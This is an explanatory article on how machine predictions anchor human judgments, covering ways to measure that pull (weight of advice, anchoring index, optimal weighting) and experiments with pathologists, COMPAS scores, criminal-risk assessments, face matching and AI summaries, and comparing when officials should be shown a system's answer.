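In the experiment with 47 participants, each person began with 15 practice cases, making a prediction before seeing the correct answer and the model's prediction. The researchers told participants that the model was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. They then gave participants 36 new cases with the model's prediction already showing. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction on eight of these, and only 58.3 per cent of the 36 predictions shown were right. They say they stated a high accuracy to induce anchoring.

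Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. On the reversed cases, they disagreed with the model 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues take this as evidence that extra time reduces anchoring. Collins notes that the result is barely statistically significant.

A larger experiment, with 479 participants, compared people who worked alone with people who saw the model's predictions. The researchers again presented the model as 85 per cent accurate, although it was right only about 60 per cent of the time in the main task. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8 per cent of the time. People who saw the predictions were right between 36.2 and 43.8 per cent of the time, depending on how much time they had and whether they knew the model's confidence. Overall accuracy was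 still between about 61 and 62 per cent in every group, because the gains from correct predictions roughly offset the losses from wrong ones.

Collins argues that "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for this. The participants had been told that the model was 85 per cent accurate, and their practice had confirmed it. They were reasonable to treat its predictions as good evidence, even though they turned out to be misleading.

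Rastogi and colleagues describe a person as combining the facts of the case, the machine's answer and any prior expectation, each with its own weight. A weight of 1 on the machine's answer is rational, and a weight above 1 is anchoring bias. Suppose a participant's own reading of a student's details favours "pass" by three to one, and the machine predicts "fail". If the machine is right 85 per cent of the time, its prediction favours "fail" by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to one. Assuming that its errors are unrelated to the participant's and that it is equally good at predicting passes and failures, the combined odds are about 1.9 to one for "fail", so the participant should follow the machine. If the machine is right only 60 per cent of the time, its prediction favours "fail" by 1.5 to one, and the combined odds are still two to one for "pass".

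Someone who follows the model in this example has given its answer a weight of exactly 1, based on the accuracy the researchers stated. The experiments measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the model, but people agree more often both when they believe the model is more accurate and when they give its answer too much weight. The effect of time is just as hard to interpret, because people who have only 10 seconds judge the case less reliably themselves and so have good reason to rely more on the model.

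Users are biased toward a machine's answer if they give it more weight than the record they know of its performance warrants. To test for this, researchers would have to give people an honest record, measure how accurate people are without help, use both to work out how much weight the answer deserves, and compare that with the weight people give it. Giving the answer too little weight would also be a bias, and Collins thinks this is the more common problem, because statistical models usually outperform people, who then adjust the models' answers too much.

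The test is the system's record "as known to the user," so an official who trusts the system because of the crest on the screen has no record to justify relying on it. But if the ministry has given its officials a false accuracy figure, they may be reasoning well, and the ministry is to blame for the errors.

### Calculating the best weight

When the answer is a number, the office can calculate the weight it deserves. Suppose the official and the system each estimate a claimant's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and neither guesses too high or too low on average. Let sh and sa be the standard deviations of the official's and the system's errors, which measure how large each one's errors typically are, and let r be the correlation between the errors. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and near 1 when the official and the system nearly always err in the same direction.

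The office combines the two estimates by giving the system's a weight of w and the official's the remaining 1 − w. The average squared error of the combination is

w²·sa² + (1 − w)²·sh² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sh·sa

and it is smallest when

w = (sh² − r·sh·sa) / (sh² + sa² − 2r·sh·sa)

If the official's typical error is 10 points and the system's is 6, the results are as follows.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the machine (w) | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error of an equal average |
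|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

The system alone has a typical error of 6. If the official's errors are unrelated to the system's, adding the official's less accurate estimate can still lower that to 5.1, because some of the errors cancel. At a correlation of 0.3, the official's estimate helps only a little, and giving the two estimates equal weight is worse than using the system alone. At 0.6, the official's estimate adds nothing.

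Giving the machine's answer a weight of 1 amounts to preemption. Under the formula, this is right, for example, when an official sees only the information the system has and uses it less well, so that the official's error is the system's error plus some unrelated error. If the system's typical error is 6 and the extra error is typically 8, the official's total typical error is 10 (since 36 + 64 = 100), and the correlation between their errors is exactly 0.6. Grundmann describes this situation, in which the expert has already made better use of everything the layperson knows. When the official has useful evidence that the system lacks, the correlation is usually lower and the official's estimate deserves some weight, as the total evidence view holds.

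Lange's conditions fit the formula too, because they are reasons to think the usual figures don't apply to the file in hand. For example, the system's typical error might be 15 instead of 6 on claims outside its tested domain. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight on the system then drops from 0.74 to 0.31.

If the system consistently gives claimants who have moved house scores that are too high, the office has to correct that bias before applying the formula. The office also needs to measure sh, sa and r, which requires a set of closed files with known outcomes and independent judgments on them. If it guesses the correlation badly, it may do worse than if it had used the better of the two estimates alone.

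### Counting the machine twice

The calculation goes wrong if the official's estimate already contains part of the machine's. Suppose the official sees the system's score first and moves their own estimate halfway towards it. If the office then gives that estimate and the score equal weight, the system gets its own 50 per cent plus half of the official's 50, or 75 per cent in total, even though the procedure appears to count human and machine equally.

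With the figures in the table and unrelated errors, a 75 per cent weight on the system happens to be almost ideal. But suppose that on another type of claim the official's typical error is 6 and the system's is 10. A true equal average would have a typical error of 5.8, slightly better than the official alone. Counting the system's answer twice raises the typical error to 7.6, so the office would do better to ignore the system.

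The office can undo the double counting if it knows what fraction of the way the official moved toward the system's answer. Suppose the system gave 80 and the official, having seen it, wrote 55. The same 55 could come from an initial estimate of 30 if the official moved halfway, about 44 if they moved 30 per cent of the way, or 17.5 if they moved 60 per cent.

With enough known outcomes, the office could instead work out sh and r from the estimates officials make after seeing the score, and the formula would then account for the pull automatically. This works only if the pull is about the same across files. It probably differs between an official who skims the file on a busy afternoon and one who has already read the payslips.

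## Measuring how far the answer moves people

How the office can measure this pull depends mainly on whether officials write down an estimate before they see the system's score.

### Weight of advice

In the judge-first order, the office has the official's first estimate, the system's score and the official's final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

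(final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an official puts a claimant's risk at 40, sees that the system gives 70, and settles on 55. The official has moved 15 of the 30 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the official kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means the official adopted the system's score.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that people can end up close to a model's prediction because they moved a long way toward it or because they started close to it. An official who finishes at 68 when the system gives 70 has a weight of 0.93 if they started at 40, but 0 if they started at 68.

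*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people typically move their estimates about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. General practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an algorithm's help moved about 54 per cent of the way. The paper also cites a rule of thumb that moving 50 per cent of the way is a rational response to independent, well-meant advice, but this is right only if the person and the adviser are about equally accurate. An office that has calculated the best weight to give its own system's answers should compare its officials' movement with that weight.

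The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and it is erratic when the two are close. An official who goes from 69 to 72 after seeing a score of 70 gets a weight of 3, although they may just have had second thoughts. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) leaves out rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first estimate. The resulting average covers only disagreements, which may be a small part of the work in an office where officials and the system usually agree.

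Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the official who started at 40 ends at 34 after seeing 70, the weight is −0.2, and if they end at 76, it is 1.2. Researchers often change such values to 0 or 1, or remove them. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* used a similar ratio to score anchoring and removed 12.57 per cent of its observations for this reason.

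Changing negative weights to 0 or removing them can hide resistance to the system. Suppose half the officials have a weight of 0.6 and the other half, who distrust the system, have a weight of −0.2. The average is 0.2, but it rises to 0.3 if the office changes the negative weights to 0, and to 0.6 if it removes them.

A normalised version keeps every value between 0 and 1 by ignoring the direction of each movement:

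|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

For the official who went from 40 to 55, the formula gives 15 / (15 + 15), or 0.5, as before. An official who moves from 40 up to 50 after seeing a score of 70 gets 0.33, but so does one who moves from 40 down to 10.

The normalised version can also count random variation as reliance. An official who ignores the system might rate the same file twice, writing 40 the first time and either 48 or 32 the second, with equal probability. If the system gives 70, the ordinary weights are 0.27 and −0.27, which correctly average 0. The normalised weights are 0.27 and 0.17, which average 0.22 even though the system had no influence.

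The office can avoid some of these problems with a regression, which estimates a single weight, w, from all the cases at once:

final = (1 − w) × first + w × advice

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend regression over ratios and add terms for differences between people. With regression, a case in which the first estimate equals the advice no longer breaks the calculation and has no effect on w. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows that, in the simple version above, w is an average of the individual weights in which each case counts in proportion to the squared distance between the first estimate and the advice. A case with a 30-point disagreement therefore counts nine times as much as one with a 10-point disagreement.

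People respond differently to advice that is far from their own estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes a study by Minson and colleagues in which people gave advice less weight the further it was from their estimate. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* found that the shift towards an anchor grew with the anchor's distance and then levelled off, so the most distant anchors moved people across a smaller share of the gap. An office comparing two systems should do so where their answers are similarly far from officials' own estimates. Otherwise, the system whose answers are further away may seem less influential for that reason alone.

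### When people see the answer first

An official who works answer-first makes no estimate before seeing the score, so the office can't calculate a weight of advice. It can instead measure the score's influence by showing two randomly chosen groups of officials different scores for the same closed file. Suppose officials shown a score of 80 give an average estimate of 62, and officials shown 40 give an average of 46. The scores differ by 40 points and the average estimates by 16, a ratio of 16/40, or 0.4. This ratio, called the anchoring index, would be 0 if everyone ignored the score and 1 if everyone copied it.

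The method comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 53 students at Berkeley first estimated 15 quantities without an anchor. The researchers used the 15th and 85th percentiles of the estimates for each quantity as its low and high anchors. Another 103 students said whether the true figure was above or below an anchor, then gave their own estimate. An office could choose its two scores the same way, so that officials wouldn't dismiss either as a malfunction.

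Researchers often use medians instead of averages so that a few extreme estimates have less influence. Zong and Guo (2022) do this in *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment*. If the office also has a group that sees no score, it can measure the pull of each score separately. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* gives the formula, which divides the difference between the anchored and unanchored groups by the distance from the unanchored group to the anchor. If the officials who see no score average 50, the pull is 0.4 for both scores. If they average 54, the pull is 8/26, or 0.31, for the high score and 8/14, or 0.57, for the low one.

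That study had no usable unanchored group, because people found it too hard to estimate how common foodborne disease was without a hint. The researchers used an official figure instead, so their measure combines the anchor's effect with any error people would have made without it.

The index is an average, so very different behaviour can produce the same figure. If every official would have written 50 without help, averages of 62 and 46 could mean that everyone moved 40 per cent of the way to the score, or that 40 per cent of officials copied the score and the rest ignored it. The office would need to look at the individual estimates to see which had happened, and each case would need a different remedy.

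The index should not be used to single out officials who are easily led. In *Assimilation to External Cues*, Rebholz, Röseler and Groß analysed data from three experiments with 344 participants and found that individual anchoring scores had no reliability, while individual advice-taking scores were highly reliable. Other differences between the experiments didn't fully account for the gap.

The index also doesn't show whether people were right to move. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives figures from an experiment by Englich and colleagues in which legal professionals rolled dice before choosing a sentence. The average sentence was 5.28 months after a roll of 3 and 7.81 months after a roll of 9. If one point on the dice counts as one month, the index is 2.53/6, or about 0.42, almost the same as for the invented benefits office. A shift of that size is plainly a mistake when the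 number comes from dice, but it may be too small when the number comes from an accurate system.

### Whether the movement helped

The weight of advice has the same limitation. The official who moved from 40 to 55 after seeing 70 has a weight of 0.5 whatever the right score is. That move cuts the official's error from 30 points to 15 if the right score is 70, but raises it from 5 points to 20 if the right score is 35.

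People may also shift their estimate without changing their decision. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, found large anchoring effects on the risk judgments of doctors and patients, but no difference in their treatment choices. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked online workers to estimate offenders' risk of rearrest and to predict whether each would be rearrested. After seeing a risk tool's estimate, participants moved their own estimates substantially towards it but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions to match it. They also often predicted rearrest even when they put the risk well below 50 per cent, so researchers can't infer people's decisions by applying a cut-off to their estimates.

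To tell whether the machine's answer helped, an evaluator needs to know the correct decision in each case. The evaluator can then count how often people changed a right judgment after wrong advice, and a wrong judgment after right advice. In the table below, officials make 100 yes-or-no decisions, see the system's answer, and decide again. Their first decisions are right in 70 cases, and the system is right in 80.

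| Official's first judgment | System's answer | Cases | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 | 4 (overturned) |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 10 (corrected) | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 100 | 76 | 24 |

The system's answers led the officials to correct ten wrong judgments and abandon four right ones, so they finished with 76 right instead of 70. They would have had 80 right if they had always followed the system, because they rejected 12 of its correct answers and only eight of its wrong ones.

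The number of switches can't replace these counts. The officials switched in 14 of the 34 cases where they disagreed with the system. If nine of those switches had been from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the officials would have switched just as often but finished with 66 right, fewer than without the system.

The four overturned judgments are 4 per cent of all cases, but a third of the 12 cases in which wrong advice could have overturned a right judgment. The evaluator should report both figures, because the first would fall if the system made fewer errors, even if officials were just as likely to follow each one.

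In the answer-first order, the evaluator can't see individual judgments change and has to compare groups. Using the table's figures, on the 20 cases the system gets wrong, officials without it would get 12 right and officials with it would get eight. On the other 80 cases, officials without it would get 58 right and officials with it would get 68. The comparison gives only the net change, so it can't separate officials who followed a wrong answer from any who became more careful after seeing one.

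### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues used several of these measures in an experiment with 28 pathology experts (25 pathologists, two residents and one staff member who wasn't a physician). More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each looked at images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may trust a test that has missed a mutation.

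The experts first assessed 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with an AI's predictions, which came with markings of the cells it had detected and example images to explain its reasoning. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images. The researchers used a working model's predictions instead of inventing them. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

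The experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one.

Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that percentage of tumour cells. Experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold in 67 of the 560 estimates they made with the AI, correcting a wrong judgment in 29 cases and overturning a right one in 38. The overturned judgments make up about 7 per cent of all 560 estimates, within the range of 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier review found in other areas of medicine. They must make up a larger share of the cases in which the expert was right and the AI was wrong.

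By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error. This is possible because the count includes only moves across the 25 per cent line. If the true figure is 40, an expert who moves from 60 to 45 reduces their error by 15 points without affecting the count. If the true figure is 20, an expert who moves from 24 to 26 adds two points of error but turns a right judgment into a wrong one.

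A regression like the one above, but with a separate weight for each source, gave the experts' own earlier estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions a weight of 0.44. The normalised weight of advice averaged 0.51. The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts relied less on poor advice but could not disregard it completely.

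These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without it. Suppose the experts had ignored the AI in the second round and made new errors unrelated to their earlier ones. Both their new estimates and the AI's predictions would still have tended towards the truth. The AI and the experts were about equally accurate, with the AI closer to the truth in 297 cases and further from it in 234. If the true percentages varied widely, the regression could then have given the AI a weight of about 0.5 even though it had no influence. Experts probably repeat some of their mistakes when they see the same image again, which would reduce this false weight.

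The difference between good and poor advice has a similar problem. If the AI's prediction is closer to the truth than an expert's first estimate, a second estimate will probably be closer to that prediction whether or not the expert looks at it. Some of the 67 switches might have happened without the AI, especially on images near the 25 per cent line. Since everyone used the AI in the second round, practice may account for part of the improvement in accuracy.

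Experts overturned right judgments in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without time pressure. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that the difference could easily be chance. Under time pressure, the AI's regression weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and its normalised weight from 0.48 to 0.54. As in the pass-or-fail experiments, people had some reason to rely more on the AI when hurrying made their own estimates less accurate. Less reliable first estimates would also have raised the AI's weight in the regression even if its influence hadn't changed.

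More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The normalised weight fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by about 0.18 from the lowest band (under five years) to the highest (over 15). Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced people may also reject accurate advice, so relying less on the AI isn't necessarily an advantage.

Reliance on the AI, measured by the normalised weight, was 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, that experts reported when working alone, a result at the edge of statistical significance. It was 0.08 higher for each extra point they reported when working with the AI. Following the AI may have made experts more confident, or confidence may have made them readier to follow it. An office therefore can't treat an official's confidence after seeing a score as a sign that the official checked it.

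### Risk scores for defendants

Courts in many US states use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Vaccaro's *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (2019) reports two experiments on the program's influence, which also appear in a joint paper with Waldo.

One experiment tested whether COMPAS scores made people more accurate. In it, 225 online workers in the United States read profiles of the same 40 real defendants, rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether that person would commit another crime within two years. Those who saw only the profiles were right 54.2 per cent of the time. Those who also saw the COMPAS scores were right 51.0 per cent of the time, and those who saw the scores with a warning about possible bias against minorities were right 53.5 per cent of the time. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant. COMPAS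 alone was right 65.0 per cent of the time.

The other experiment tested whether the scores acted as anchors. Vaccaro and Waldo lowered each score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. Both groups rated the same defendants. The low-score group's ratings averaged 3.88 and the high-score group's averaged 5.96, so the low group's average was 35 per cent lower. Vaccaro describes it as 42.3 per cent lower, which is the difference divided by the midpoint of the two averages.

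Vaccaro and Waldo calculated an anchoring index for each defendant and report an average of about 0.57. The two groups' overall averages differed by 2.08 points, which suggests a smaller index. If the scores shown to the two groups had always been six points apart, the index would be 2.08/6, or about 0.35. That gap was narrower for defendants whose original score was below 3 or above 7, but even an average gap of five points would give only about 0.42. The pull is substantial by any of these figures.

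The results are compatible partly because the first experiment compared how many predictions were right, while the second compared how high the ratings were. If scores had corrected ten predictions in every 100 and made ten correct ones wrong, accuracy would have stayed the same although a fifth of the predictions had changed. The real scores do seem to have changed people's predictions, since Vaccaro found that they altered their fairness on some measures even though accuracy didn't improve. Outcomes were more favourable for white defendants than for Black defendants.

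The scores also differed, as some were real and others had been raised or lowered. Vaccaro and Waldo suggest that people and COMPAS judge defendants in similar ways, and a real score close to someone's own estimate could not change it much. Altering the scores created a gap between the two, which made any influence easier to detect.

The scores may also have moved people's ratings more than their yes-or-no predictions, as Fogliato and colleagues found with another risk tool. If so, people could have moved their ratings much closer to COMPAS's scores without gaining much of its accuracy when they predicted who would reoffend.

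An evaluator who ran only the accuracy experiment might have concluded that people ignored the scores. Asking the participants would not have settled this because, according to Vaccaro, they could only sometimes tell when a score had influenced them.

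## Deciding when to show the answer

If people can only sometimes tell when a score has influenced them, telling them to disregard it is unlikely to help much. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people took an AI's judgments into account even when told to ignore them. An office has more control over when its officials see the answer, and it can choose among five arrangements, each with its own drawbacks.

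| When the official sees the answer | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| With the case | The mark is already on the file | The mark can change how the official reads the file, and the office gets no independent judgment |
| On request | The official asks for the mark if they want it | Officials ask when they feel unsure, so nothing catches a confident mistake |
| After a recorded judgment | The official writes down a judgment, sees the mark and may revise | Every file needs a full human judgment, and the official may still abandon a correct one |
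| Only on disagreement | The official writes down a judgment, and the mark appears only if it differs | Every file needs a full human judgment, and nobody notices a mistake that the official and the system share |
| Never | The official and the system judge separately, and a second official settles any disagreement | Each disagreement takes up a second official, and shared mistakes still get through |

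### Answer first or judgment first

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) compared showing people the machine's answer alongside the case with showing it after they had recorded a judgment. The screens imitated RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend, and had one button to confirm the system's assessment and another to change it.

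In the first experiment, 150 Spanish laypeople read three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Each case came with seven witness statements, which either all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence. Participants also saw an assessment that they believed came from an AI system. The assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

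The answer-first group (76 people) saw the assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment with the assessment off the screen. The judge-first group (74 people) gave their own judgment first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed it.

| Percentage of participants who were right | Answer-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, last case (AI wrong) | 36.8 | 66.2 |
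| Own judgment, both earlier cases (AI right) | 63.2 | 35.1 |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment, last case | 34.2 | 43.2 |

On the last case, the assessment was wrong, and the judge-first group did much better before seeing it. On the earlier cases, the answer-first group did better by almost as much, because the assessment they had just seen was right.

Judging first protected people only until they saw the answer. In the judge-first group, 49 people were right about the last case before they saw the wrong assessment and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 changed from a right judgment to a wrong one. The group still did better than the answer-first group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

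Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's wrong assessment, 15 in the answer-first group and ten in the judge-first group. Another 58 were right (26 and 32), and 67 chose "medium" (35 and 32). Some of those 67 may have leaned towards "medium" from the start, since two of the seven statements in each case were somewhat ambiguous. But at least 17 people in the judge-first group gave up a correct judgment, and at most ten of them can have endorsed the AI's assessment, so at least seven moved to "medium". They moved part of the way towards the AI's answer, like the benefits official who believes "low", sees "high" and writes "medium". An office that counted only how many people confirmed the AI's assessment would conclude that five in six had resisted it, although more than half of them also got the case wrong.

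In the second experiment, 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries judged nine cases, three of which came with a wrong assessment. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous statements, so the cases were easy. Participants gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a high probability of guilt.

| Average rating of guilt | Answer-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|
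| AI wrong, statements suggest innocence | 28.2 | 18.1 |
| AI wrong, statements suggest guilt | 70.8 | 79.8 |
| AI right, statements suggest innocence | 16.9 | 18.9 |
| AI right, statements suggest guilt | 81.3 | 77.8 |

Wrong assessments moved the answer-first group's ratings nine or ten points in the wrong direction, while correct ones moved them only two to four points closer to what the statements suggested, and neither of these smaller differences was statistically significant. Agudo and colleagues infer that correct AI support is less useful than it seems. The easy cases may explain part of this, because people who can already see the right answer gain little from getting the same answer from a machine.

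Once everyone had seen the AI's answer, the order again made no clear difference. When they confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, 29.5 per cent of those who saw the answer first and 31.3 per cent of those who judged first were right on all three cases where the AI was wrong.

In two earlier experiments summarised by Agudo and colleagues, judging before seeing the machine's answer gave better results. In Green and Chen (2019), people estimated the probability that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. In Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered before seeing its suggestion did better than those who saw it first, though it still influenced both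 groups.

The response scale may explain some of the disagreement between these results. Green and Chen's participants could move a few points towards the algorithm, and a small move towards a fairly good estimate usually helps. In Agudo's first experiment, the smallest possible move from a right answer was to "medium", which counted as wrong.

People can still change an estimate after writing it down. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had recorded their own estimates two weeks earlier and still moved about halfway to the AI's.

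### How often the machine can be wrong

Hiding the machine's answer until officials have judged the case protects them from its mistakes but also deprives them of its correct answers. Agudo's first experiment can illustrate this trade-off.

The calculation needs people's accuracy on each of the two cases where the AI was right, but the experiment reports how many people were right on *both*. If everyone in a group had the same chance of being right on either case, and being right on one didn't affect their chance of being right on the other, then the chance of being right on a single case is the square root of the chance of being right on both. That gives about 59 per cent for the judge-first group (√0.351) and 79 per cent for the answer-first group (√0.632).

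If the machine is wrong in a share e of all cases, the accuracy of people's own judgments is

answer-first: 0.79 × (1 − e) + 0.37 × e

judge-first, before seeing the answer: 0.59 × (1 − e) + 0.66 × e

People judge more accurately when they see the machine's answer first, unless the machine is wrong in more than about 41 per cent of cases. If it is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, people would be right about 75 per cent of the time after seeing its answer and 60 per cent of the time judging alone.

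This calculation is a weaker argument for showing the answer first than it looks. A machine that is wrong 41 per cent of the time is right 59 per cent of the time, about as often as the people who judged alone, so the calculation mostly confirms that a machine's answer helps people when the machine is more accurate than they are. A machine that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would be right 90 per cent of the time by itself, well above the 75 per cent that people reach with its help.

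The 41 per cent figure is only an illustration, because it depends on several assumptions. If the people who were right on one of the two cases were always right on the other, the break-even point would be 49 per cent. The figure also depends on treating "medium" as a mistake, counting all mistakes as equally serious, and assuming that people would respond the same way to a machine that was wrong more often.

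The break-even point is very different in the second experiment. A right assessment improved ratings by an average of 2.75 points and a wrong one worsened them by 9.55, so the two effects would cancel out at an error rate of about 22 per cent. Since the improvement wasn't statistically significant, the true break-even point could be close to zero. An office that wants a figure for its own work has to run the comparison on its own closed files.

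### Summaries above the evidence

The machine's answer that people see first may be a summary rather than a verdict. Many websites now put an AI-written summary above the original material, and an office might do the same with a claimant's file.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions* with Amazon's summaries of customer reviews. Their 278 American participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated their attitude toward each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, again after reading either the summary or four customer reviews, and once more after reading the other. The researchers reworded each summary to make a positive and a negative version.

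On average, the summary moved people's attitudes about 0.89 points in its direction when it came before the reviews and about 0.39 points when it came after. The reviews moved people about equally whether they came first or second. The experiment measured each shift as it happened, so it doesn't directly show how much of the summary's early influence remained at the end. When the reviews contradicted the summary, people moved strongly towards the reviews.

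Participants also underestimated the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews for about 16 per cent of the products they rated, but it had influenced them more than the reviews did for 27 to 28 per cent. An official who calls a summary unhelpful may still have been influenced by it when reading the file.

The position of a summary mattered less in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), which showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on disputed health questions, with an AI summary at the top, in the middle or not at all. Including a summary shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Moving it from the middle to the top added 0.17 of a standard deviation when the summary stressed harms and 0.10 when it stressed benefits, though the effect for benefits could have been due to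 chance. Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

Wang and colleagues made people give a rating before they could see the next source. In the experiment with search results, people could read the summary first even when it appeared in the middle of the page. Moving a summary to the end of an office's file may therefore change very little if it is still one click away.

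### On request, or only on disagreement

Kokje and colleagues tested two ways of showing the answer less often. Their participants, non-experts living in Germany, looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. An AI model's predictions were right for 92.5 per cent of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's prediction with half of the pairs and could ask for it on the other half. They asked for it 26.5 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When people asked, they tended to follow the prediction, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but made more of their own.

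An official who can ask for the machine's mark will probably do so for files that seem difficult, when they are most likely to accept the mark without question. They won't ask about a file they have confidently misread. Providing the mark on request is helpful, but the office can't count on it to catch the official's mistakes.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict of "match" or "mismatch", but in some cases they saw the similarity score behind it only if they asked. They asked in 12.6 per cent of those cases. This time, when people asked, they were less likely to follow the AI and did worse, mainly because they rejected correct predictions. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide and for a score when they already doubt the verdict. Since participants chose when to ask, they may also have asked about harder pairs, which would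 make their results look worse regardless of the score's effect.

The remaining experiment had 86 participants and three conditions: no AI, the AI's prediction alongside each pair, and the prediction only when it contradicted a decision the participant had already made. Both ways of showing the prediction improved accuracy over no AI, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Accuracy was 93.2 per cent when the prediction appeared only on disagreement, slightly better than the AI's own 92.5 per cent.

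The errors were different, however. The table gives them as percentages of all decisions.

| Type of error | Prediction always shown | Prediction shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct prediction | 5.58 | 4.01 |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 2.12 | 0.90 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so never saw its prediction | – | 1.92 |

People who saw the prediction only when it disagreed with their own answer accepted fewer wrong predictions. But they sometimes made the same mistake as the AI on their own, and then nothing on the screen prompted them to look again. With these shared mistakes included, they agreed with a wrong prediction in 2.82 per cent of decisions, compared with 2.12 per cent when the prediction was always shown. These percentages are uncertain because the experiment included few wrong predictions.

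People should also trust the AI less when it disagrees with them. The published percentages imply that the AI contradicted participants in about 15 per cent of decisions, and that it was right in about 64 per cent of those. An official who knows only that a system is right 92.5 per cent of the time will trust it too much in the cases where its answer appears. The office should tell officials how often the system is right when it disagrees with them.

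Kokje and colleagues' participants handled this fairly well, switching to the AI's answer in 59 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 16 per cent of those where it was wrong. Even so, they kept about four in ten of their own mistakes after the AI contradicted them. Because of such results, Kokje and colleagues favour delaying the answer in high-risk work such as passport control, and showing it straight away where time matters more.

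### Two judgments and a third person

In the experiments so far, the official has the last word after seeing the answer. The office could instead keep the official's judgment and the system's separate, accept the result when they agree, and ask a second official to decide when they don't. Agudo and colleagues also suggest that someone else should decide when the person and the AI disagree.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement a hybrid confirmation tree and compare it with giving people the AI's advice. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, they paired the judgments people had made without AI in every possible way, with one person as the first judge and the other as the tie-breaker.

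The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points on the pooled data. It needed the tie-breaker in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

This does not test the judge-first order against the answer-first order, because in at least two of the sets, on rearrest and deepfakes, the people who received advice had already recorded their own judgment and could then revise it. The tree did better than that arrangement too. Its advantage seems to come from what happens after the first judgment, since the person who made it never has to decide whether to give it up.

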